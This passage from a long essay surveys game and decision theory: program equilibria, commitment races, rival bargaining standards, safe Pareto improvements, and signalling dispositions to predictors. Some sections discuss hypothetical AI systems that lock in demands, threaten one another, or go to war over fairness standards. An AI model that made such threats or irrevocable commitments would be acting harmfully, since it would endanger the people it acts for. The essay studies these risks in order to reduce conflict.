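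Uniqueness here depends partly on the order of moves. If Alice chooses her café first and Bob sees where she goes, the theory selects the north, provided that neither is indifferent between the ways of missing each other. If Bob goes first, it selects the south. The theory doesn't apply if they choose simultaneously, because neither sees the other's move. Both meetings are also outcomes that no other outcome improves on for everybody, so that criterion can't help them choose between the cafés.

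### Which programs a population adopts

Two studies from 2026 ask which equilibrium a population of programs reaches if the more successful programs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including FairBot and its opposite, and worked out how each fares against the others in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. The equilibria fall into three groups:

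- In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. FairBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria, and each player submits it at least a ninth of the time.
- In the second, which contains a single equilibrium, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5 each.
- In the third, both always defect and get 0.

In simulations with eight programs, every random starting population ended in the fully cooperative group. With ten programs, 97.5% did. With the original eight but the opposite assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved, 95.9% did. Cooperation also generally increased as the programs could learn more about their opponents, except in narrow ranges where they could learn little.

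These results narrow the possibilities considerably, but they depend on the list of programs, random starting populations and a long process of selection. Two designers who each submit one program can't rely on such a process. The game also has only one outcome that rewards both players for cooperating, so the simulations test whether programs will cooperate but don't make them choose between rival ways of cooperating.

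Rival ways of cooperating do appear in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). One player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either shares a sum equally or takes it all. The strategies are short documents in ordinary English, and a language model reads both and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. In a strategy called Mirror, the dictator shares if and only if the other player would share with her. When both players use Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. The model chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the model rather than the strategies. Two other models, one from a different company, each agreed with the first on more than 96% of decisions. The models already had a common way of reading the strategies, which settled a question the texts had left open.

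Two of Glass's nine strategies enforce different ideas of good conduct. The Cooperation Coalition takes from selfish players and from players who share with selfish players. Chivalry treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. Since the Coalition takes from players who always share, Chivalry takes from the Coalition, and the Coalition takes from Chivalry in return. Glass started 2,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of the nine strategies, under strong selection for high payoffs. In 79.6% of them, the Coalition flourished and Chivalry and unconditional sharers almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry and unconditional sharers survived and the Coalition almost disappeared. The initial proportions of the two rival strategies alone predicted the result 91% of the time.

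Players cooperate in both kinds of population, but each kind is hostile to the other's norm. A newcomer who could perfectly read every strategy in the population she joined would still do badly if she had written her own strategy for the other kind.

Oesterheld discussed this difficulty in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which makes it harder to choose one. In a symmetric game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural target is the best outcome that treats both players alike. In less symmetric games there may be many equilibria that favour different players, even when the players can enforce agreements. He was interested in focal points but thought many game theorists would say it is hard to say anything about them. The formal models show that programs can predict each other without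 contradiction and so can cooperate. To apply these models to Alice and Bob, somebody still has to decide which café the programs should coordinate on.

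## Commitment races and rival standards of fairness, 2019 to 2026

Alice and Bob each do best with an inflexible program against one that copies its opponent, so each wants to commit to an inflexible program first and let the other adapt. In a commitment race, each player tries to bind itself before learning how the others have bound themselves. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger of such races in general terms in *The Commitment Races problem*, and notes that people had been thinking about it since 2009.

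### Binding oneself early

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. Schelling's house buyer relied on a seller of this kind.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken that shows what an early commitment can gain (Alice's payoff comes first):

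| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Alice can bind herself to dare, and Bob will find out. If he is still free to choose, he swerves and she gets 5. If he has already bound himself to dare, they crash and she gets −9. When the probability that he is still free is *p*, her expected payoff from binding herself is 5*p* − 9(1 − *p*). If she waits, she can swerve if she finds that he has bound himself. Her expected payoff from waiting is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), assuming that they both swerve if neither is bound. She should therefore bind herself if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If Alice and Bob each put the probability at 90%, each expects 3.6 from binding and 2.8 from waiting, so both bind themselves and each gets −9.

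"Early" here means early in what an agent has learned about the others, not early in time. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others at its own pace and makes choices along the way, and it can yield only to commitments it already knows about. Suppose Alice commits herself on Monday, and Bob commits himself on Friday without having heard of her commitment or worked it out. His commitment is as firm as if he had acted first. But if Alice had predicted Bob's commitment on Monday and adapted to it, he would have won the race although he acted later. Slepnev's human player won $9 this way from an agent that could foresee his choice.

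A player may have a reason to stop reasoning about another player, because that reasoning can reveal what the other will do. Kokotajlo thinks that such players would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each gains by committing sooner and knowing less. A player in a hurry may overlook something obvious.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, describes two AI systems in its April 2026 agenda for research on conflict between such systems. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before it can check what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clash. But a rival that expected such a promise could safely demand more, so each may prefer not to make one.

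Kokotajlo made his claims tentatively and was not certain that the problem is a big one. He considered the objection that serious threats and damaging fights are rare among people. He replied that people can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He also thought that concern for reputation might restrain such systems less than it restrains people.

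### Updateless agents

Following UDT may not end the race. An agent who follows it chooses its policy before observing anything, and Demski (2019) argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this works well only while the other players are not doing the same. Players who respond to what they learn have to treat the UDT agent's policy as fixed, so the agent can bully them or make itself impossible to bully. Two UDT agents have to choose their policies at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Players with other decision theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on experience of how others behave, whereas a UDT agent chooses its policy from a standpoint before that experience.

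Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing policies instead of actions doesn't help, because a policy is more complicated than an action, and players who need to be early have less time to choose it. The café game had the same feature once Alice and Bob could choose between insisting and following.

Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve learning from repeated play, whether real or imagined. Demski thinks even proof-based programs fit this pattern. One can calculate what FairBot does by stepping through imagined rounds, in which "provably cooperates" amounts to "has cooperated in every round so far". FairBot then behaves like grim trigger, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but as the folk theorems show, it also makes many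 worse outcomes stable.

Copies of one UDT agent can coordinate more easily than separate agents because they start from the same prior, meaning the beliefs they held before observing anything. Dai's two numbered copies succeeded because they shared a program and a list. Separate agents might not share a prior. People's beliefs are often similar because they learned from the same world, but agents who set aside what they have learned lose that source of agreement. Demski compares this with moral theories that ask everybody to reason behind a veil of ignorance, and asks how they could all know they had chosen the same veil. He suggests that agents might learn which problems to treat in an updateless way, but doesn't know whether that would help them coordinate.

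Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between learning and bargaining strength. He starts from a bet called Counterfactual Mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives her $1,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once she has seen heads, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, but she does better overall if her choice doesn't depend on what she has seen.

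In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does has the same weakness as Brams's omniscient driver. Soto argues that she can't escape it by learning everything and then ignoring whatever weakens her position, because her method of deciding what to ignore would respond to what she had learned, and the other driver could exploit that too. She has to decide in advance which facts her choice will depend on, and the best decision depends on her prior.

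Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide how to react, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto seems right, since Yudkowsky's argument shows that learning need not harm a single agent, but not that two agents' policies will be compatible.

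### Two standards of fairness

If both players expected each other to follow a norm of fairness, it could settle the matter, as equal division did for most of Schelling's respondents. Equal shares are less obvious when the players' positions differ.

Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on payoffs *x* for her and *y* for him. They can have any pair, with neither payoff below zero, that satisfies

*x* + *y* ≤ 12 and *y* ≤ 6,

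and both get 0 if they disagree. Two well-known standards give different answers.

- **The Nash solution**, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement. When *x* + *y* = 12, the product *x*(12 − *x*) is highest at *x* = 6, so the solution is (6, 6).
- **The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution**, from 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could possibly get. Alice could get at most 12 and Bob at most 6, so *x* must be twice *y*. The solution is (8, 4), which gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum.

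Without the limit on Bob's payoff, both standards would give (6, 6). Bob can argue that the limit should make no difference, because it rules out only divisions that neither standard would have given. Alice can answer that (6, 6) gives him the most he could get, but gives her only half of the most she could get. Somebody could sincerely hold the principle behind either argument.

If each insists on the more favourable standard, Alice demands 8 and Bob demands 6. The total is 14, which is more than the 12 available, so both get 0. The possible combinations are:

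| | Bob demands 6 (Nash) | Bob demands 4 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 8 (Kalai-Smorodinsky)** | 0, 0 | 8, 4 |
| **Alice demands 6 (Nash)** | 6, 6 | 6, 4 |

Each standard is an equilibrium if both players use it. Alice should demand 8 if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will settle for 4, and Bob should demand 6 if he is more than two-thirds sure that Alice will settle for 6. If both are 80% sure, both make the higher demand and get nothing. They also miscoordinate if each generously adopts the standard that favours the other, because Alice then claims 6, Bob claims 4, and 2 is left unused.

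The two standards narrow a continuous range of divisions to two, but Alice and Bob still need a focal point to choose one. Kokotajlo imagines the same disagreement between two AI systems. Each resolves early on to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that a more attractive standard would remove the main difficulty. He distinguishes bargaining problems, in which players prefer different efficient outcomes, from problems in which everyone prefers the same outcome and needs only a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, a player may recognise the fair division and still expect to gain by demanding more. DiGiovanni still thinks fair demands will be more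 common than aggressive ones, because more opponents will accept them.

### Removing the gain from unfair demands

A player can refuse unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Alice proposes a division and Bob, who believes in the Nash solution, can accept or refuse. If she asks for an amount *x* greater than 6, he accepts with a probability just below 6/*x*. When she asks for 8, he accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, so she averages slightly less than 6 and would do better to ask for 6.

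If Alice asks for 8 anyway, Bob averages about 3 under this policy. He would get 4 if he always accepted, and both would get nothing if he always refused. If Bob makes the proposal instead and Alice considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair, she accepts his demand for 6 just under two-thirds of the time, and both average about 4.

DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky in which the players make a series of counteroffers. Each starts from the division they consider fair, then offers divisions that are steadily worse for themselves and slightly worse for the other player. Suppose each player gives up 1 for every 0.1 the other loses. Bob's offers run from (6, 6) to (5.9, 5) and (5.8, 4), and Alice's run from (8, 4) to (7, 3.9) and (6, 3.8). The two series meet at about (5.8, 3.8). Each player gets a little less than if they had accepted the other's standard at once, so neither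 gains by being stubborn against an equally stubborn opponent.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a harsher rule for dividing a pie. Each side commits to a claim without looking at the other's. If the claims overlap, each side cuts the other's share to what its own claim leaves over, then destroys another half point of that share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. Two claims of 51% leave each side with 47%. Without the extra destruction, a player could claim 70% at no risk. She would get 70% from an opponent who claimed only 30%, and against a tougher opponent she would get no less than if she had made a modest claim.

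If both sides claim *d* per cent, and *d* is at least 50, the rule leaves each with 200 − 3*d* per cent. Two claims of 60% leave only 20% each, and two claims of two-thirds leave nothing. For Alice and Bob's demands of 8 and 6, the same rule gives 4 and 2. The different responses compare as follows:

| What happens when Alice wants 8 and Bob wants 6 | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither ever gives way** | 0 | 0 |
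| **Alice proposes, and Bob accepts 75% of the time** | 6 | 3 |
| **Bob proposes, and Alice accepts two-thirds of the time** | 4 | 4 |
| **They make worsening counteroffers** | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| **Each destroys part of the other's share** | 4 | 2 |
| **Alice gives way** | 6 | 6 |
| **Bob gives way** | 8 | 4 |

All of these remedies are better than complete refusal, but making clashes milder also makes insisting less risky. When a clash left both players with nothing, Alice needed to be 75% sure that Bob would give way before she demanded 8. With the counteroffers, each needs to be only 10% sure that the other will give way. Clashes could therefore become much more common.

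DiGiovanni describes a player who refuses to take part for this reason. Suppose Bob is confident that Alice will back down if a clash would be disastrous. He expects the counteroffers to embolden her, so he opts out. Alice could promise to demand no more than she would have without the procedure. But Bob would have to verify what she would have done in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than checking an ordinary promise.

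### What the players believe about each other

Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent makes a fair demand and refuses unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible, even if everyone agrees on what is fair.

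Nearly everyone would adopt the policy without communicating only if the agents reasoned so similarly that one agent's choice determined the others'. Sharing a decision theory would not be enough, because two agents could apply the same theory to different models of the situation. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a method that works against some opponents can fail against others.

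The second assumption has a different weakness. Bob refuses to adapt his policy to Alice's because he doesn't want her to exploit him. She may refuse to adapt hers for the same reason, so he has little reason to be sure that she will. A commenter suggested that an agent would moderate its demands on seeing that others refuse unfair ones. DiGiovanni answered that an aggressive agent can reverse the argument by committing to a high demand and waiting for the others to see that refusing is pointless.

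Soto reaches a similar conclusion and doubts that greater intelligence would help by itself. Players get better at a fixed task as they become more capable, but a Go player who improves doesn't find it any easier to beat a copy of themselves. Bargaining may be like this, because better reasoners can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share. He gives a probability below 50% that most superintelligent systems would easily coordinate on efficient outcomes and settle on a similar degree of updatelessness. He thinks they might all converge on a focal point of never exploiting what another agent has worked out by reasoning, but considers this not very likely because they may start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converge.

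The 2025 post describes its author's initial view that a superintelligence could solve the problem easily, because there is no real hurry. An agent can avoid simulating the others, think for as long as it likes, and commit before looking at their commitments. An opponent who has already made an irrevocable commitment gains nothing from it if the others commit before looking. The author also expected superintelligent players to understand their own and each other's biases well enough to choose nearly compatible claims.

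The argument therefore depends on the players' priors being accurate and similar enough to keep the overlap small. Under the pie rule, the players still lose everything if each claims two-thirds. Alice and Bob disagree less than that about what is fair, but under the same rule they lose half of the 12 available.

On 13 April 2025 the author lowered their estimate of the chance that the solution works to 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately enough to be open to its threats. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could resolve to refuse all ultimatums except those from players who bound themselves before realising that it would make this exception. The exception avoids some losses, and it cannot have encouraged those players, since they did not foresee it. But if agents generally make this exception, players who bind themselves blindly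 win after all.

A commenter had argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if only an inflexible successor of the decision-maker remains. The author replied that this works only if the earlier decision-maker could somehow take the refusal into account. Even a simple mind might be able to do so if it could imagine some of the simpler reasoning inside a more complex one. By the end, the author claimed only that the pie rule might keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

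DiGiovanni and Soto assume much less, since their argument requires only that priors might differ. They argue for doubt without predicting disaster. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and Soto thinks most strategic reasoning is probably safe. They have the better argument on the narrower question of whether intelligence alone guarantees coordination.

### Making conflict less costly

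If players can't agree on a standard of fairness, they might still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to how a conflict plays out that leaves no one worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), in which people give new instructions to the representatives who play a game for them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives the example of two parties who, instead of going to war over territory, hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

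Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to do this in Chicken without making anybody bolder. They add an option for Bob to concede, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0 whatever she does. Bob would never choose it on his own, since swerving always gives him a higher payoff. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6, so the players can share the difference.

Alice and Bob agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" simultaneously and commit in advance to what follows each pair of announcements. If she announces "dare" and he announces "swerve", he concedes and she gives him 3 of her 8 units of payoff. If both announce "dare", a random device makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve, which gives each an average payoff of −2.

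| Announcements | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Alice dares, Bob swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Alice swerves, Bob dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the players' incentives the same, so Alice should still dare only if she is more than 5/6 sure that Bob will swerve. The counteroffers changed the incentives because they improved only the outcome of a clash. Alice and Bob can accept the agreement even if each expects to win. But a driver who expects to win 5 would refuse to toss a coin for who swerves, since the toss is worth only 3 on average.

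The guarantee depends on how people play equivalent games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that proofs in this field typically assume that players never use an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The experiments on focal points give reason to doubt that people satisfy the second assumption, because changing the labels can change what they choose. It would therefore be prudent to keep the original labels for the announcements.

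Such agreements are not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Announcements with agreed consequences allowed a safe improvement in about 9% of the games, and in 46% if the players could also pay each other. In most of that 46%, only one player could gain. Random games may not resemble real conflicts, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often real disputes allow an improvement.

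In Chicken without the option to concede, payments between the drivers don't help, because every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both drivers announce "dare". In that case the drivers avoid the crash, but the payment leaves them with a combined −18, the same as if they had crashed. If each announces "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, and the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, to the buyer. The drivers divide the price and are better off whatever happens. The buyer takes an ordinary gamble and must have no influence on what they announce.

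Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this could bring the original problem back. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer for programs that can read each other. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 reverses those values, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both insisted. If they would clash and both propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they adopt it. Otherwise, each keeps to its original plan.

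They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where everyone gets their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Nobody expects to lose bargaining power by accepting that point. In the meeting example, this guarantees each owner 1. Alice and Bob's efficient divisions run from (6, 6) to (12, 0), so it guarantees Alice 6 and Bob nothing. This prevents the worst result for Alice, but it doesn't settle which of the two standards of fairness to use.

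For this result, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the proof requires players to commit simultaneously and verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Without such checks, a player may worry that others will demand more because a clash has become less harmful. Checking only the response to a refusal may not be enough. A player might demand 60% whether or not the other takes part, but she would have demanded only 50% if she had known from the start that the other would refuse.

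The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule out these improvements before then. One method, the surrogate goal, gives an agent an extra concern that its maker doesn't share, so that others will threaten that concern instead of something the maker values. The agent gives in as often as before, but its maker loses much less if somebody carries out a threat. It may matter whether the agent adopts the surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An agent that adopts the goal first has something to lose when it decides how much to demand, but a maker who fixes the demands first, knowing that future threats will target the surrogate, has little reason to keep the demands low.

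## Signalling a disposition to an imperfect predictor: what the existing theories leave out

Renegotiation and similar agreements require players to be able to check how each other's programs would have responded. Someone who predicts people from their faces, voices and reputations can check very little and may misread them completely. Stuart Armstrong discusses this case in his 2026 post on predictors, where an agent has a disposition that a shrewd human would reward but cannot reliably show it.

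### Predicting what would have happened

Armstrong separates two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will do, and nothing she sees before choosing depends on the forecast. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight because she can't see what it put in the opaque box. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker forecasts whether the traveller would pay him if he took her to town, and if he predicts that she wouldn't, she never gets there. Armstrong finds the same kind of forecast in ordinary bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who avoids a greedy offer is acting on a forecast that the other player would refuse it, though that refusal never happens.

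His main example is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill devised as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn her to death. A long-dead predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right and that the bomb is in Left. FDT recommends Left, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb and so save $100. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that this agent knows the bomb is there and that she will gain nothing by burning.

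Armstrong points out that if the predictor simulates the agent reading the note, she has to write the note before she knows the result, so the note can't report it. The story works if the predictor instead imagines the agent finding both the note and the bomb, leaves both if the agent would take Right, and leaves neither if the agent would take Left. She then behaves like a ransomware gang. The gang can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return, but if the company refuses, the gang has wasted its effort and has trouble with the police. It therefore attacks only companies it expects to pay.

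A policy of refusing keeps the gang away unless the gang misjudges the company. Suppose it misjudges a fraction ε of companies, and losing the data would cost *L* dollars. Refusing then costs ε*L* on average, and paying costs 100(1 − ε). With an error rate of 1%, the company should refuse if the data are worth less than $9,900. With the error rate in Bomb, that threshold rises to about 10²⁶ dollars. Armstrong accepts that a company with this policy will occasionally lose its data when $100 would have saved them. He doubts that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the single act.

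Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, judges the act. In his example, a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting his victims demands $1 from a man whom exposure would ruin. Schwarz says the man would be insane not to pay, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also describes another way to become hard to blackmail. A man too proud to submit prefers ruin to paying, so he will refuse even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

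Pride only protects him if blackmailers can recognise it. The same is true of the company's policy. If the gang never attacks, the company never gets to prove it would have refused, so the gang has to judge from other evidence, such as the company's reputation.

### From nationality to simulation

Armstrong's "pragmatic" FDT tells an agent when to treat a prediction as depending on her choice. She follows four steps:

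1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she would expect to gain from it.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere in the world that match her own decision process, so that each choice she might make corresponds to a particular output.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also fixed the matching output. She allows for the possibility that the match is an illusion, in which case the world ignores her choice.
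4. She adopts the best of these policies if it is worth more than CDT's recommendation, and otherwise she follows CDT.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she assigns probability *p* to a match with the predictor, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty if there is no match. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $501,000. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $500,000 × (1 − *p*), which is more than $501,000 if *p* is above 0.002.

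Armstrong applies the method to a range of predictors:

| Predictor | What it goes by | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Crude** | Nationality: Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box | Both boxes |
| **Shrewd human** | A good but limited gut sense | Usually both boxes |
| **Simulator** | A run of the agent's own decision process | One box |
| **Simulator facing a sharper agent** | The same, but she can tell whether she is in the simulation | One box if simulated, both if not |

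MacAskill objected that FDT's advice must switch at some arbitrary level of sophistication. Armstrong accepts that it can switch several times, because the advice changes whenever a useful match appears or disappears. In the crude case, Scots who realise that the predictor looks only at nationality can take both boxes and find the opaque one full. An English agent could profit by faking a Scottish accent only if the accent fooled the predictor, which would then be relying on accent instead of nationality.

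The advice about the shrewd human is harder to explain. Armstrong thinks the agent's decision process is really connected to this predictor's forecast, and with the usual prizes, his own steps favour one-boxing even if the chance of a match is very small. He hesitates, apparently because the agent wants to do better than plain one-boxing by taking one box if the predictor can read her and both if it can't.

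### A sharp predictor and a blunt one

A simple model shows how much that better policy is worth. With probability *s* the predictor is sharp, meaning it reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box only if she would one-box with a sharp predictor. Otherwise it is blunt and fills the box with probability *b*, whatever her policy is.

Suppose first that the agent can't tell which predictor she is facing. Her expected winnings are

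- $1,000,000 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*] from one-boxing, and
- $1,000,000 × (1 − *s*)*b* + $1,000 from two-boxing.

The terms containing *b* cancel, and one-boxing is better if *s* is above 0.001. As in Newcomb's problem, the threshold is the small prize divided by the large one. Bentham's Bulldog uses a version with prizes of $1,000 and $2,000, where one-boxing is better only if the predictor is sharp more than half the time. At those stakes, Armstrong's advice to take both boxes when facing most human predictors would be reasonable.

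If the agent can tell the two apart, she can one-box with a sharp predictor and two-box with a blunt one. This conditional policy always does at least as well as one-boxing, and on average it gains an extra (1 − *s*) × $1,000. For example, if *s* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| **Always two-box** | $201,000 |
| **Always one-box** | $800,000 |
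| **One-box only with a sharp predictor** | $800,400 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from one-boxing with sharp predictors, and the condition adds only $400. It also exposes the agent to a large loss if she takes a sharp predictor for a blunt one. Suppose she misjudges either kind with probability *e*, and a sharp predictor foresees her mistakes. Compared with always one-boxing, the conditional policy then gains

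$1,000 × (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) − $999,000 × *se*.

With *s* at 0.6, this is positive only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in 1,500. Even if only a tenth of predictors are sharp, her error rate must be below 0.9%. She would need to judge predictors much better than a shrewd human judges agents.

### When the prediction depends on what others do

So far *b* has been fixed. A blunt predictor can't read individuals, but it may set *b* according to how people usually behave. If everybody always one-boxes, an accurate blunt predictor will fill every opaque box, and everybody gets $1,000,000. If everybody adopts the conditional policy, they all take both boxes from blunt predictors, which learn to leave the opaque box empty. With *s* at 0.6, average winnings then fall to $600,400. Yet a single agent who switches from always one-boxing to the conditional policy gains $400, because her switch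 hardly affects *b*.

More generally, if adopting the conditional policy lowers *b* by an amount *d*, her winnings change by

(1 − *s*) × ($1,000 − $1,000,000 × *d*).

The gain becomes a loss when *d* exceeds 0.001, whatever the value of *s*. So the agent has to know how much *b* depends on her policy, and the answer differs between decision theories. Suppose a blunt predictor sets *b* equal to the share of agents who would one-box with it. A causal decision theorist counts only what her choice causes, which is nothing if the predictor has already filled the box. A follower of FDT counts everyone whose choice would change with hers. If they make up more than a thousandth of the population, she should always one-box. But the model doesn't define this group, and FDT has no agreed method for identifying its members.

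Sharpness can depend on expectations too. Suppose the predictor can pay to look closely at an agent and so learn her policy. A correct forecast is worth 1 to it and looking costs 0.05. Agents can't tell whether it has looked. The game has three Nash equilibria:

| | Agents who one-box | How often the predictor looks | Its action if it doesn't look | Each agent's average | Predictor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
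| **Trusting** | 95% | 0.1% | Fills the box | $1,000,000 | 0.95 |
| **Wary** | 5% | 0.1% | Leaves it empty | $1,000 | 0.95 |
| **Cynical** | None | Never | Leaves it empty | $1,000 | 1 |

If everyone one-boxed, the predictor would have no reason to look, and two-boxing would become safe. In the trusting equilibrium, just enough agents two-box to make looking worthwhile, and the predictor looks just often enough to leave agents indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. Alice's decision about simulating Bobble's system had a similar structure. Payoff dominance rules out the wary equilibrium but neither of the other two, because the agents prefer the trusting one and the predictor prefers the cynical one.

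### Visible marks

An agent might help a blunt predictor by wearing a mark, such as a green ribbon, to show that she will one-box. If ribbons are free, this won't work for long. Once predictors fill the box for anyone with a ribbon, people who intend to take both boxes will wear one too, since it gets them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. When everyone wears a ribbon, the predictor can't use it to tell who will one-box.

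Unequal costs could prevent this copying, as in Spence's model of hiring. A full box is worth an extra $1,000,000 to either kind of agent, so the mark would have to cost one-boxers less than that and two-boxers more. But unlike Spence's workers, one-boxers and two-boxers may differ only in which boxes they will take. An agent who has paid for the mark can still gain $1,000 by changing her mind and taking both.

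A bond would be much cheaper. If the agent would forfeit slightly more than $1,000 by taking both boxes, she will one-box even under CDT and never pay the forfeit. A blunt predictor who sees the bond can therefore safely fill the box. But unless someone can enforce the bond and she can prove to the predictor that it exists, she still has to rely on her face and voice.

In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, one commenter argued that the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker reads from the traveller's face what she believes she will do, and doesn't run her algorithm. On a strict reading of FDT, the traveller would then have no reason to pay when she reached town. She would even spend $50 on a temporary false belief that she was going to pay the $100. So even if nobody can produce an expression at will, someone who can alter her own beliefs may still be able to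 produce it. Another commenter replied that people who try to follow FDT are probably quite predictable to other people. Someone answered that accuracy isn't enough for FDT unless the prediction depends on the algorithm, but later allowed that the traveller's beliefs might themselves depend on the algorithm's output.

Even marks that nobody can fake may leave a coordination problem. Suppose that only sincere one-boxers can keep a steady voice or hold a steady gaze when they meet a predictor, but nobody can manage both at once. A predictor that could check both would accept either. If it has time to check only one, the agent has to guess which:

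| | Predictor checks the voice | Predictor checks the gaze |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxer steadies her voice** | Full box | Empty box |
| **One-boxer steadies her gaze** | Empty box | Full box |

Either mark could come to mean "one-boxer", just as one lantern could mean land or sea. Without a convention, an agent who picks a mark at random finds an empty box half the time.

Neither mark yet conveys the conditional policy that Armstrong's agent had in mind. Suppose a steady voice came to mean "I will one-box with anyone who understands this". To benefit from the condition, the agent would have to find out whether the predictor had understood. She could look for a sign, such as a nod, but then they would need a convention about nods, and the predictor would have a reason to nod even if it had not understood.

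Any predictor that looks can also see a visible mark, including any that, like Upsilon, reward people for being willing to take both boxes from somebody else. Even if the incentives from such predictors cancel out when the predictors are only imagined, an agent deciding whether to display a mark needs to know which ones will actually see it.

### What the predictor would have thought

To choose a disposition, an agent must compare what the predictor would infer from each one, including those she doesn't have. FDT makes this comparison by supposing that her decision algorithm gives a different output. Since an algorithm is a mathematical function, this means supposing that a false mathematical statement is true.

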